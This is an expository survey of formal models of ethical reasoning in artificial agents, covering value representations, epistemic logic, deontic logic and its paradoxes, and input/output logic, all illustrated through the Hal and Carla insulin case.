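# Formal models of value-laden reasoning in artificial agents

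## Values, duties and information in one worked case

A formal model of value-laden reasoning uses logic or mathematics to describe how an artificial agent chooses when its choice affects things people care about, such as a life, someone's property or a patient's privacy. An agent here is any system that selects actions, whether a robot or software. The model includes what the agent values, what it must or must not do, what it knows or believes, and a procedure for making a choice based on these. Philosophers and legal theorists developed many of the methods for human conduct, and computer scientists have since adapted them for machines.

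A *value* is something an agent treats as worth promoting or protecting, such as life, property or privacy. A *norm* is a rule that makes an action or a state of affairs obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often only under a condition. "Do not take other people's medicine" is a norm, and so is the conditional rule "if you take it, replace it". Many norms exist to protect values, but Sileno and Zurek (2026) point out in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* that a norm may fail to promote the values behind it, and that someone therefore has to keep checking norms against values.

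### Good and bad, right and wrong

Philosophers have long distinguished evaluative judgments, which use words like "good", from deontic judgments, which use words like "ought". Hurka (2014) writes in *Value Theory* that the theory of the right specifies which actions are right and which are wrong, while the theory of value specifies which states of affairs are good and which are evil. Pain, for example, is bad but cannot be wrong, because it is not an action.

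Evaluative judgments usually come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value theory* (2008) describes the study of value as concerned with which things are good and how good they are. *The Semantics of Good and Right as Gradable Adjectives* (2020) takes up David Wolfsdorf's linguistic account, on which "good", like "tall", picks out a measure on a scale.

Compliance with a norm is a different sort of thing. Once a norm applies and the facts are in, conduct either complies or it doesn't. A driver facing a red light stopped or failed to stop, though two drivers who both stopped may have driven with very different degrees of care. Sileno and Zurek turn this contrast into a computation. Norms are constraints, and together they mark out an acceptable region, AR, of pairs (s, a), where s is a state and a is an action. Values supply a function v(s, a) that the agent tries to make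 as large as possible. In state s the agent picks

a\*(s) = the action a that maximises v(s, a), subject to (s, a) lying in AR.

In some states no action lies in the acceptable region. The agent then cannot obey all the norms in force at once and faces a *dilemma*.

The line between graded values and yes-or-no norms is less firm than this suggests. Values don't need numbers, since a ranking is often enough, even one that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Value judgments can also be translated into norms, such as the obligation "choose the best action" or the prohibition "never fall below this threshold", though Sileno and Zurek note that the translation loses something. Daniel Lassiter goes further and holds that "ought" itself sits on a scale, with the same mathematical form as the scales of decision theory but with moral value in place of personal advantage. *From Actions to Obligations*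 (Cignarale, 2026) adopts this view. Ordinary speech gives it some support, because people call some wrongs worse than others. But one can accept that breaches vary in seriousness and still hold that whether one occurred is a yes-or-no matter. The yes-or-no reading is also useful to someone building a machine, because it provides a test that conduct can pass or fail.

### What the agent cannot rule out

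An agent cannot use either kind of judgment to settle a choice without some view of the facts. Its *information state* is everything it knows or believes at the moment of choice, including what it cannot rule out. Logicians represent this with *possible worlds*, each of which is one complete way things might be. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which statements are true in each, and a relation linking each world to the worlds the agent could not rule out if that world were actual. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. If a hospital robot has not checked whether a patient has eaten, the patient has eaten in some of those worlds and not in others, so the robot believes neither that the patient has eaten nor that the patient has not.

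For knowledge, Cignarale adds the usual requirement that the relation link every world to itself. The actual world is then always among those the agent considers possible, so whatever the agent knows is true. Beliefs can be false, because an agent may have ruled out the world it is actually in. A choice can therefore be judged by two standards. An action is *subjectively optimal* if it is best given what the agent believes, and *objectively optimal* if it is best given how things actually are.

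### Behaving well and reasoning about it

Many machines behave acceptably without any of this apparatus. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is close. The philosopher James Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents because their designers built ethical considerations into the way they work. An explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics, not only *according to* it. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) defines it as an agent that can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and decide what to do in them. When principles conflict, it can work out a resolution that fits the facts.

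Moor's scheme has two further categories. Ethical impact agents only have effects that matter ethically, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will, and his main example is normal adult humans. He recommends that robot ethics aim for explicit agents and leaves open whether machines could ever be full ones. He also concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, uses "full" differently, for any system with an embedded explicit ethical model, including Moor's explicit agents.

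A sharper disagreement concerns what makes an ethical agent explicit. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue that a machine is still only an implicit ethical agent if it receives a table with a number for each outcome and calculates which action yields the highest number, just as a calculator that adds correctly is not reasoning morally. They also object that Moor's test requires inspecting the machine's internal logic, which may be impossible in complex systems. Their own test needs no such inspection and has two conditions. Some theory of which actions are ethical must predict the agent's behaviour better than any known rival, and it must be impossible for anyone to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions.

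Under the second condition, an agent that is proven always to act well no longer counts as explicit, which is awkward for anyone who builds formal models. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this because they are concerned with legal liability, where it matters whether a harm counts as a product defect or a bad decision. Moor's version is more useful for building a model because it depends on whether the values and duties are somewhere in the system where a person can read, dispute and change them. The point about the table still applies, though, because a reader can dispute very little in numbers with no record of what they stand for.

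### Three families of model

Deontic logics start from norms and add operators to ordinary logic: Oφ for "φ is obligatory", Pφ for "φ is permitted", Fφ for "φ is forbidden", and O(φ | ψ) for "φ is obligatory given ψ". A modeller can then write that taking medicine is forbidden and that paying for it is obligatory given that one has taken it. The duty to pay is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which takes effect when the agent has broken another duty. Deontic logics stay close to the wording of laws and codes and give yes-or-no verdicts, but they are weaker at handling information. Cignarale finds that, with a few notable exceptions, there is still limited work systematically combining them with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief.

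Utility-based models start from values and put numbers on them. Each possible outcome of an action gets a value and a probability. The action's *expected utility* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For example, an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5. The calculation accounts for uncertainty, but the modeller has to place every value on one scale and find a source for the numbers. Verheij met a related difficulty when modelling evidence with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. The networks often required far more numerical assumptions than anyone could reasonably supply.

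Argumentation models start from reasons for and against. Phan Minh Dung's *argumentation framework* of 1995 consists of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which attacks which. A set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks the set is attacked by a member. Often several sets are defensible, and the framework gives no ground for choosing among them. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes and introduces *audiences*, each defined by a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacker. For example, one side may argue for raising income tax to promote equality, and the other for lowering it to promote enterprise. Both arguments may be sound, and which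 one prevails depends on how the audience ranks the two values.

### Hal and Carla

All three families can be applied to one small case. It comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), and Christie (2006) retells it in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. Before he falls into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but he gets in, makes sure he is leaving enough for her daily dose, and takes what he needs to survive.

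Coleman was interested in what Hal owes afterwards. Drawing on a distinction between infringing a right and violating it, he argues that Hal infringes Carla's property right but does not act wrongly, and so does not violate it, provided that he compensates her. Coleman compares the case to a Minnesota judgment of 1910, in which a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock through a storm and the owners had to pay for the damage to the dock. Christie answers that the judgment concerned property sacrificed to save other property, and that nobody has to pay compensation for property destroyed to save a human life. He treats using or consuming another person's property differently. In his view, no private person has a privilege to do that over the owner's objections, even with an offer to pay. In an earlier book, Christie argued that a penniless Hal would still be justified, since nobody should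 die for being poor, and that even a Hal who can pay therefore has no obligation to do so.

In Coleman's version, Carla is never in danger because Hal checks that she has enough insulin. Bench-Capon remarks that people usually include this check to keep the danger to her out of the discussion. Computer scientists have found the case more instructive without the check. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, contrast the certain threat to Hal with a potential threat to Carla. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, considers a variant in which Carla is a pharmacist and the danger falls on another diabetic who relies on her. An objection that she is well stocked would assume something Hal cannot know, since she may have let her supplies run down.

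In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, the uncertainty is about money. Carla will survive if she can pay for new insulin or if Hal can compensate her. Each of them either has money or has none, which makes four possible starting states. Hal knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does, so he can only narrow the four states to two.

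In a simpler version of the case, Hal will die unless he takes Carla's insulin. He does not know whether she has a spare dose, and if she has none, she will die if he takes it. Philosophers present the case without numbers, but utility-based models need them. For easy arithmetic, let the probability that she has no spare be 0.1, the disutility of a death 100 and the disutility of taking property 5.

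| | Carla has a spare dose (chance 0.9) | Carla has no spare dose (chance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hal takes the insulin** | Both live; he takes property (5) | Hal lives, Carla dies; he takes property (100 and 5) |
| **Hal leaves it** | Hal dies, Carla lives (100) | Hal dies, Carla lives (100) |

The table already contains a moral judgment because it gives Hal's death and Carla's the same weight. Atkinson and Bench-Capon separate three senses of "should". In the prudential sense, an agent considers only its own interests; in the moral sense, it considers everyone the action affects; and in the legal sense, what it should do depends on a legal system with authority over it. A purely prudent Hal would give Carla's death no weight, so the equal weights reflect a moral view. They do not settle whether Hal must pay her back, which depends on norms.

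Hal faces a conflict of values because no action open to him protects both his life and Carla's property. He also cannot tell which column he is in, and this missing fact determines which values conflict. In the left-hand column, he must weigh his life against Carla's property, while in the right-hand column he must weigh it against her life as well as her property. The missing fact matters only because Carla's life has weight. If it had none, taking the insulin would mean a loss of 5 in either column, and the spare dose would make no difference to the choice.

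A model can go wrong in its values and duties or in its information. An agent with the single norm "do not take other people's property" and no term for life has nothing to weigh against that norm, however accurate its facts. An agent that weighs property and life correctly but records "Carla has a spare dose" as settled drops the right-hand column, so it reaches the same verdict whether the real chance of killing her is one in a thousand or nine in ten.

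An agent's conduct alone may not reveal which fault it has. If it leaves the insulin where it is, it may overrate property or overestimate the danger to Carla, and correcting one error would not correct the other. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor suggests testing a machine's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify its own. He thinks the second test is more credible because people often disagree about ethics. Hal's case gives another reason to prefer it, since a justification that sets out the costs and the open worlds separately shows where the mistake lies.

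## How to write down what an agent values

The table for Hal's case gives a death a disutility of 100 and taken property a disutility of 5. It doesn't show whether the badness belongs to the act of taking, to the whole situation that follows or to single facts within it. It also doesn't show why a death is exactly twenty times worse, whether the same figures would hold in a hospital, or whether Hal must find the best option or may choose an acceptable one. Anyone who writes down an agent's values has to decide these things, and four published representations differ on them.

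### What a value attaches to

Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, attaches values to propositions, which are statements that hold in some possible worlds and fail in others. The formula Vφ means "the agent has the value that φ", and Kφ means "the agent knows that φ". Hal's values might be V(Hal lives), V(Carla lives) and V(Carla's property is untouched). Only worlds that the agent cannot rule out count, so a value is formally a set of such worlds. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies:

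w ⪯ u if and only if Sat(w) ⊆ Sat(u),

where Sat(w) is the set of the agent's values that hold in w. A world that satisfies all the agent's values is ideal. If each of two worlds satisfies a value that the other lacks, the agent cannot compare them.

Values in this logic obey very few rules. Mary, who is planning a party, values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, but she doesn't value inviting both because they have just split up. Someone may also value reopening schools with masks but not value reopening them whether or not masks are worn. Lorini does keep a rule that ties values to knowledge. If the agent knows that two statements hold in exactly the same worlds, it values both or neither. Suppose Hal knows that Carla has no spare dose. Then she lives exactly when he leaves the insulin, so he values both her living and his leaving it, or neither. If he can't rule out a spare, he can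 value one without the other.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach values to transitions from one state to the next. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) argues that this leaves unclear which fact in the new state promotes or demotes the value. In its system, Value-based Formal Reasoning, the agent gives each proposition a separate weight for each value.

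In *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, Badea (2022) instead scores actions, using the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS). An action gets +1 on a value if it is in the spirit of that value, −1 if it goes against it and 0 otherwise. A value can be almost anything, including a consequence, an intention, a duty or a virtue. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), by contrast, holds that each moral theory needs its own representation, because utilitarianism works with numbers, deontology with duties and virtue ethics with character. Badea's uniform scores make it easy to swap theories, but a −1 does not show whether the action breaks a duty or has a bad result.

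Values can also attach to arguments, as in Bench-Capon's frameworks. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead bases reasons on values, then builds arguments from those reasons.

### Ranked or measured

People often find it easier to rank values than to say how much more one matters than another. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, report that three doctors in Barcelona agreed on an order for four values at their hospital: justice, then avoiding harm, then patients' autonomy, then providing benefit. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks people to rate values from −1, for a value they oppose, to 7, for one of supreme importance, but he argues that reasoning about values should use the order these ratings imply.

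Rankings become laborious as a model grows. *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* (Zurek and Mokkas, 2021) adds numbers to an earlier model of Zurek's because that model required too many declared orderings. With ten options and five values, a modeller needs 50 numbers to record how far each option promotes each value. Comparing the options in pairs on each value could take 225 judgments, and the modeller would still have to compare one set of values with another. Numbers avoid these comparisons, though Zurek and Mokkas concede that nobody yet knows which kind of input is easier to obtain. Numbers also give more information than a ranking, which can put life above property but can't show how small a risk to life would justify taking someone's property.

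Badea combines the two. The modeller sorts the values into layers called *strata* and ranks the strata. Within a stratum, MARS adds up an action's scores, with weights if the modeller wants them. It prefers action a to action b if a has the higher total in some stratum and the two tie in every stratum above:

Σ w(v)·i(a, v) > Σ w(v)·i(b, v), summed over the values v in that stratum,

where i(a, v) is the score of action a on value v and w(v) is the weight of v. This lets a modeller say that no amount of property outweighs a life without having to rank one life above another. It works best with coarse scores. Badea allows finer ones, but exact ties then become rare, so a minute difference in the top stratum usually decides the matter and the lower strata hardly count.

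### Whether the ranking changes with context

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, build their model on social psychology, where many researchers describe values as abstract ideas about what is desirable, which guide behaviour and differ in importance. They represent a value as a *taxonomy* (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows from general nodes to more specific ones, and I gives each node an importance, for example between −1 and 1. Most nodes carry labels such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", but the bottom nodes are properties that a computer can check. A parent node's importance is an average of its children's, so it can't be high if all of theirs are low.

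To adapt a taxonomy to a new context, the modeller keeps the nodes and changes the importances. Osman and d'Inverno's example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understands fairness as balanced give and take, where nobody should ask for more help than they offer. A second community supports older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer, so it understands fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. In its taxonomy, give and take has an importance of 0 and even division 0.9. The single mothers then adopt even division alongside give and take, with importances of 0.7 and 0.8.

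The model scores behaviour by how far it satisfies each property:

alignment = (sum of importance × degree of satisfaction) ÷ number of properties.

If give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and even division has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, the alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.475. The formula divides by the number of properties, not their total importance, so a community that satisfied both completely would score only 0.75. This makes it hard to compare scores from contexts where the properties have different importance.

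Other designs keep the ranking of values fixed. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) includes written instructions for language-model agents that rank care above authority and authority above purity, and tell the agent to satisfy the highest-priority value involved in a conflict. Context then only determines which values are involved. Without such instructions, the priorities may shift in ways nobody intended. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models favoured protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, when answering open-ended questions than when answering multiple-choice ones. Adding a detailed order of values to the models' standing instructions improved their agreement with a target ranking by 14%, which Liu and colleagues call moderate success. When priorities change under a context-based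 taxonomy, a person can at least look up which value's importance changed.

### The best or the good enough

Lorini's logic picks out the best worlds, and MARS picks out the most preferred actions. Many philosophers object that a morality that always requires the best is too demanding. In response, *satisficing* consequentialists hold that an agent may choose consequences that are less than optimal but good enough.

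Wyner and colleagues turn this idea into a filter. Each agent has a *value profile*, which sets a threshold for every value. The agent also gives each proposition a weight on each value, and then

p is acceptable if and only if there is no value v with weight(v, p) < threshold(v).

Someone who cares little about taste has a low threshold for it and will drink good or bad coffee, while someone with a high threshold will drink only good coffee. Suppose the thresholds for two values are 1 and 2. A proposition with weights of 2 and 2 passes, as does one with weights of 1 and 3. A proposition with weights of 2 and 1 fails, and would still fail if its first weight were 100. A proposition never fails because of a value that has no bearing on it.

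To get from acceptable propositions to acceptable actions, Wyner and colleagues use STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971. STRIPS describes an action by what must be true beforehand, what must be false, what the action makes true and what it makes false. They add the restriction that everything an action makes true must be acceptable. In one of their examples, ordinary STRIPS would use an action that achieves the goal but also brings about an unacceptable fact, while the modified version excludes it. The restriction does not require the agent to remove unacceptable facts that were already true. A stricter, optional rule requires an action to remove any unacceptable facts among its own preconditions. Wyner and colleagues call the first attitude "liberal" and the second "totalitarian". They ran their examples of the basic restriction in the programming language Prolog.

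Thresholds let a model specify when a value has been promoted enough. One beer may promote happiness, but eight will bring a hangover, and a model that treats every further promotion as a gain cannot represent this. Zurek and Mokkas similarly use minimum levels as "abstract goals" from which an agent works out what to bring about.

However, the filter doesn't choose between two acceptable plans, a problem Wyner and colleagues leave for future work. It also rules out trade-offs. If "Hal has Carla's insulin" falls below Hal's threshold for property, he may not take it, however much he values his life. And if the modeller treats leaving the insulin as doing nothing, that option has no effects to check, so it passes the filter even though Hal dies.

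### Hal in two notations

Badea works through Hal's case in MARS. Each action is scored on Hal's life, Carla's life, and property, in that order. Taking the insulin scores (1, −1, −1), and leaving it scores (−1, 1, 1). A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top stratum, Carla's in the second, and property in the third, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top stratum, where each action totals 0. Property then breaks the tie, so he leaves the insulin.

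The −1 for Carla's life treats the danger to her as certain. If Hal knew she had a spare dose, neither action would affect her survival, and both scores on her life would be 0. Taking the insulin would then total 1 in the top stratum and leaving it would total −1, so the egalitarian Hal would take it. His values are the same in both versions, and only his information differs. MARS has no place to record what Hal knows, so someone has to turn his information into scores before the calculation begins.

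In Lorini's logic, the same three values apply to four worlds that Hal cannot rule out:

| World | Values that hold in it |
|---|---|
| Hal takes the insulin; Carla has a spare | Hal's life, Carla's life |
| Hal takes the insulin; Carla has no spare | Hal's life |
| Hal leaves the insulin; Carla has a spare | Carla's life, property |
| Hal leaves the insulin; Carla has no spare | Carla's life, property |

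No world is ideal. Taking the insulin when Carla has a spare is better than taking it when she has none, but neither outcome is comparable with leaving it. Hal can therefore rationally choose either to take the insulin or to leave it. Lorini's logic cannot express that life matters more than property, because Lorini leaves priorities among values to future work. MARS can express this by putting lives in a higher stratum. Unlike MARS, however, Lorini's logic can express that Hal doesn't know whether Carla has a spare, separately from how much he values her life.

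If Hal doesn't know whether Carla has a spare, and he cares about the two lives but not about property, the only best world is the one where he takes the insulin and she has a spare. Under Lorini's definition of choice, he can then rationally choose to take the insulin and cannot rationally choose to leave it, even if a spare is extremely unlikely, because the logic contains no probabilities. He can also "rationally choose" that Carla has a spare, which isn't up to him. The definition ranks worlds without separating what the agent controls from what it doesn't know, so it needs an account of action before a machine could safely act on it.

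### The Swansea review

*A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (Morgan and Wyner, 2025) surveys how researchers represent values. Morgan and Wyner searched three databases and the papers of two workshops for open-access work in English published since 2000. They found 399 articles, kept 57 after reading titles and abstracts, and answered the same nine questions about each.

Many of the articles never define "value". Those that do usually define it as "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Morgan and Wyner list 36 articles that represent values as states or objects, typically as named items in a set, with a separate rule for what promotes them. Twelve use functions that assign a number to a state or an action, and four use numerical weights or levels. A few articles appear in more than one group. Four more leave values implicit. One describes a system for allocating school places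 that is meant to promote equality but contains only conditions on things like grades and disability.

The limitation raised most often was the complexity of reasoning in a real environment, followed by doubt about whether a framework would work beyond its own examples. Morgan and Wyner also found the notion of preference unclear. Someone may prefer apples to oranges because of taste, but a ranking of the two fruits would not record that reason.

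The search required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation". The review does not cite Lorini's logic, MARS, or Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, so its counts cover one line of research rather than all work on representing values.

### Where moral conflict comes from

The review called for more work on how values, goals and preferences fit together. Morgan and Wyner (2026), in *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, offer a logical formulation. In it, goals are propositions about the environment that the agent wants to achieve, values help create those goals, and preferences rank actions with respect to a goal. Moral conflict arises when no action respects all the agent's values.

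On this account, the values on a list don't conflict by themselves. Hal could value life and property for years without conflict, until an accident leaves him with no action that respects both. A dilemma requires conflicting requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* also defines it. Hal may have no duty to take the insulin, in which case he still faces a moral conflict but not a dilemma.

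The definition leaves open whether the facts or the agent's beliefs decide if an action respects a value. Suppose again that Hal cares only about the two lives. If Carla has a spare dose of insulin, taking her insulin respects both lives and his values don't conflict. If she doesn't, they do, but Hal doesn't know whether she has one. Lorini counts values as conflicting only if the agent can't envisage a world that satisfies them all. Hal can envisage one, so by this definition his values don't conflict. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) uses a definition by Damm and colleagues, on which an agent faces a conflict if, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly outperforms the others. Hal does face such a conflict, because taking the insulin is clearly better only if Carla has a spare. Damm and colleagues' definition is the most useful for a machine that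 should ask for help when its values conflict, because the machine can apply it without knowing the missing fact, and it counts the possible danger to Carla as a conflict.

### Whether a label means anything

Any representation that lists values by name is open to the objection that the names are only strings of characters to a program. The program would behave the same if someone renamed "privacy" to "value 7". The word has no content until someone links it to observable facts, such as who opened a patient's file. In MARS, for example, the label "Carla's life" in Hal's case had no effect until Badea supplied a score.

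Lorini's logic largely avoids the problem by attaching values directly to propositions. Lorini also shows that people can use the same word for a value and disagree about what it means. Ann and Bob both deplore unfair acts, but Ann thinks an act is fair if it aims at the greatest total benefit, while Bob thinks a fair act should most benefit the worst-off person. A model that recorded only "fairness" for both would leave out this difference.

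Osman and d'Inverno accept that a machine may need only the checkable properties to align its behaviour, but they keep the labels for the people who have to discuss and revise those properties. The community supporting older people could reject give and take as a reading of fairness because the taxonomy separated the general idea from the test for it. The label and its explanation are also the only reason a reader can notice a mistake in the printed formula for balanced give and take. The formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, so a member who asks for help ten times and offers it once passes the test, which is the reverse of what Osman and d'Inverno intend.

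Another reply is that values get some of their meaning from one another. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) criticises work that treats privacy as a static concept with predefined preferences. It follows Schwartz in treating values as a system in which some support or oppose others, so that power and achievement, for instance, may conflict with benevolence. A model can include such relations before anyone has decided what to measure, but the relations alone do little to define each value. If a diagram shows only that power and benevolence oppose each other, swapping the two labels doesn't change what it means.

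A machine that has to act needs its values linked to observable facts, and whoever writes that link has considerable power over what each value means. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract values and engineers to define the properties that link them to facts. For example, hospital staff might agree that privacy matters most, but an engineer would still decide whether a nurse who opens the wrong file has breached it.

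## How to write down duties, permissions and exceptions

Hospital staff who agree that privacy matters most still need rules that a nurse or a robot can follow, such as "do not open the file of a patient you are not treating". Rules raise problems that a list of values doesn't, because they have exceptions, they conflict with one another, and people break them, which brings other rules into effect. The best-known deontic logic handles all of this badly, and much of the later work in the field repairs it.

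### Obligation as truth in every acceptable world

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes standard deontic logic as the most cited and studied system in the field. It grew out of a 1951 proposal by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The system takes the obligation operator O as basic and defines permission and prohibition from it, with ¬ for "not":

Pφ = ¬O¬φ and Fφ = O¬φ.

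So an act is permitted if its omission is not obligatory, and forbidden if its omission is obligatory.

Formulas about duties and permissions are interpreted using possible worlds, as formulas about belief are, but the relation between worlds is different. Each world is linked to the worlds that are acceptable relative to it, in which everyone does everything obligatory. Oφ is true if φ holds in all of these worlds, and Pφ is true if φ holds in at least one. The actual world need not be one of them, so Oφ can be true while φ is false, as when someone breaks a duty. The only requirement on the relation is that it links every world to at least one acceptable world.

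Two axioms carry most of the weight, with → for "if … then":

K: O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ)

D: Oφ → ¬O¬φ

Under K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if Hal ought to phone Carla, and it ought to be that he apologises if he phones, then he ought to apologise. D excludes conflicting duties. It holds because there is always an acceptable world. If φ and ¬φ were both obligatory, both would be true in that world, which is impossible.

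A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. The rule is mostly a technical convenience, but together with K it makes whatever logically follows from something obligatory also obligatory. If φ logically entails ψ, then φ → ψ is a logical truth and therefore obligatory, so by K, Oφ implies Oψ.

### Three failures

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out a problem with the rule that if something is a duty, whatever it entails is also a duty. "The letter is mailed" entails "the letter is mailed or burned", so a duty to mail the letter brings with it a duty to mail or burn it, which burning the letter would fulfil. Some logicians think the problem is just a confusion, or say that the conclusion sounds odd because nobody who knew the stronger duty would mention the weaker one. Whether Ross's paradox causes problems for a machine depends on how the machine uses its duties. A program that must satisfy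 every duty still can't burn the letter, because the duty to mail it remains, but a program that counts how many duties each option fulfils would give burning some credit.

The same rule gives an unwanted result for repayment. Suppose Hal ought to repay Carla for the insulin he took, and a modeller writes this as "it is obligatory that Hal took the insulin and repays her". The rule then implies that it is obligatory that Hal took the insulin.

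The second failure involves dilemmas. Someone who promises Jones a meeting, and promises Smith not to hold that meeting, seems to have two duties, Oj and O¬j. D makes this pair contradictory, yet people do make such promises. Even without D, the rest of the logic combines the two duties into a single duty to do the impossible, O(j ∧ ¬j), where ∧ means "and". Since everything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory, a result logicians call *deontic explosion*.

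Defenders of axiom D reply that standard deontic logic is about duties all things considered. If a parent has agreed to meet a friend for lunch and their child starts choking, the parent's only such duty is to get the child to hospital. The reply is reasonable, but it means a machine can use the logic only after something else has resolved the conflict between duties.

The third failure concerns contrary-to-duty obligations. Let t stand for "Hal takes the insulin" and r for "Hal compensates Carla", and set aside for now whether his emergency excuses him:

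1. O¬t: he ought not to take it.
2. O(¬t → ¬r): it ought to be that if he does not take it, he does not compensate her.
3. t → Or: if he takes it, he ought to compensate her.
4. t: he takes it.

By K, lines 1 and 2 give O¬r. Lines 3 and 4 give Or. So Hal both ought and ought not to compensate Carla, which contradicts D, even though the four English sentences describe an ordinary situation.

Roderick Chisholm published the original version of this puzzle in 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. Rewriting the conditionals doesn't solve it, because a rule that someone had to lay down then follows from another line. If line 3 becomes O(t → r), it follows from line 1 alone, and so does O(t → Hal burns down Carla's house). If line 2 becomes ¬t → O¬r, it follows from line 4, because in logic such a conditional is true whenever its "if"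 part is false.

Dropping line 2 removes the contradiction, but the result is still absurd. O¬t and Or together mean that in every acceptable world, Hal leaves the insulin where it is and pays for it anyway. This happens because one set of acceptable worlds has to represent both what Hal should have done and what he should do now that he has taken the insulin.

In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) used the automated theorem prover Hyper to test a version of the puzzle about theft. It has four statements: a person ought not to steal, they ought to be punished if they steal, they ought not to be punished if they don't, and they do steal. Hyper found the statements inconsistent. Furbach and Schon recommend such checks for large sets of norms, where contradictions are easy to miss. In this example, though, the logic causes the inconsistency, so a failed check doesn't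 show that a rule is bad.

### Ranking the worlds

One repair ranks worlds from better to worse instead of splitting them into acceptable and unacceptable. It also treats conditional obligation as a single unit, O(ψ | φ), rather than building it from O and →. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) traces the idea to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis and states that O(ψ | φ) is true if the best φ-worlds are all ψ-worlds.

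In the best worlds, Hal leaves the insulin and pays nothing, so O¬t is true. Worlds where he takes it and pays come next, and worlds where he takes it and doesn't pay are worse still. Among the worlds where he takes it, the best all include payment, so O(r | t) is also true. The two formulas don't contradict each other, and the duty not to take the insulin still holds after Hal breaks it.

The drawback is that "he ought to pay" no longer follows from "he took it" and "if he takes it, he ought to pay", because the best worlds overall are still the ones without payment, whatever Hal actually does. Supporters of this approach therefore often allow the inference when the condition is settled, meaning nobody can now change it. Once Hal has injected the insulin, he took it in every world still open to him, and in the best of those he pays.

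James Forrester's example shows why the inference is restricted. A man ought not to kill, but if he kills, he ought to kill gently. If the inference were always allowed, a correct prediction that he will kill his mother would give him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her. With the restriction, a machine has to track which facts are still avoidable as well as which are true.

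### Norms as rules instead of statements

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats a norm as a pair (a, x), read "given a, it ought to be that x", rather than as a statement that is true or false. The logic is a procedure that takes facts as input and returns obligations as output. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) describes four versions. The simplest collects the facts and their logical consequences, finds every pair whose first part is among them, and returns the second parts with their consequences. The other three add a rule for reasoning by cases, a rule for feeding outputs back in as inputs, or both (*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, 2023).

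Hal's norms become (always, ¬t), (¬t, ¬r) and (t, r), and the input is t. The simplest version returns ¬t and r, so he ought not to have taken the insulin, and he ought to pay. The pair (¬t, ¬r) does not apply because ¬t is not a fact. But chains of duties require the feedback rule, which adds outputs to the input. If someone ought to visit Tom, and ought to bring him a letter if they visit, only a version with feedback yields the duty to bring the letter. In Hal's case, feedback adds the duty ¬t to the input alongside the fact t, and the output becomes contradictory.

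*Constrained* input/output logic deals with this by removing norms, keeping only the largest sets whose output is consistent with the facts. For Hal there is just one such set, which leaves out "do not take the insulin", and its output is r. Steen gets the corresponding result for Chisholm's neighbours and notes that duties a person has violated are missing from the output even though they are, in principle, still in force. The output is therefore useful for deciding what to do next, but a program that had to report Hal's breach would need to compare the facts with the original norms.

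The two promises produce two largest sets, each containing one promise. A modeller can keep only the duties that both sets produce, which leaves no duty either way about the meeting, or keep the duties that either set produces, which leaves both duties. The logic can represent the dilemma without explosion but doesn't resolve it.

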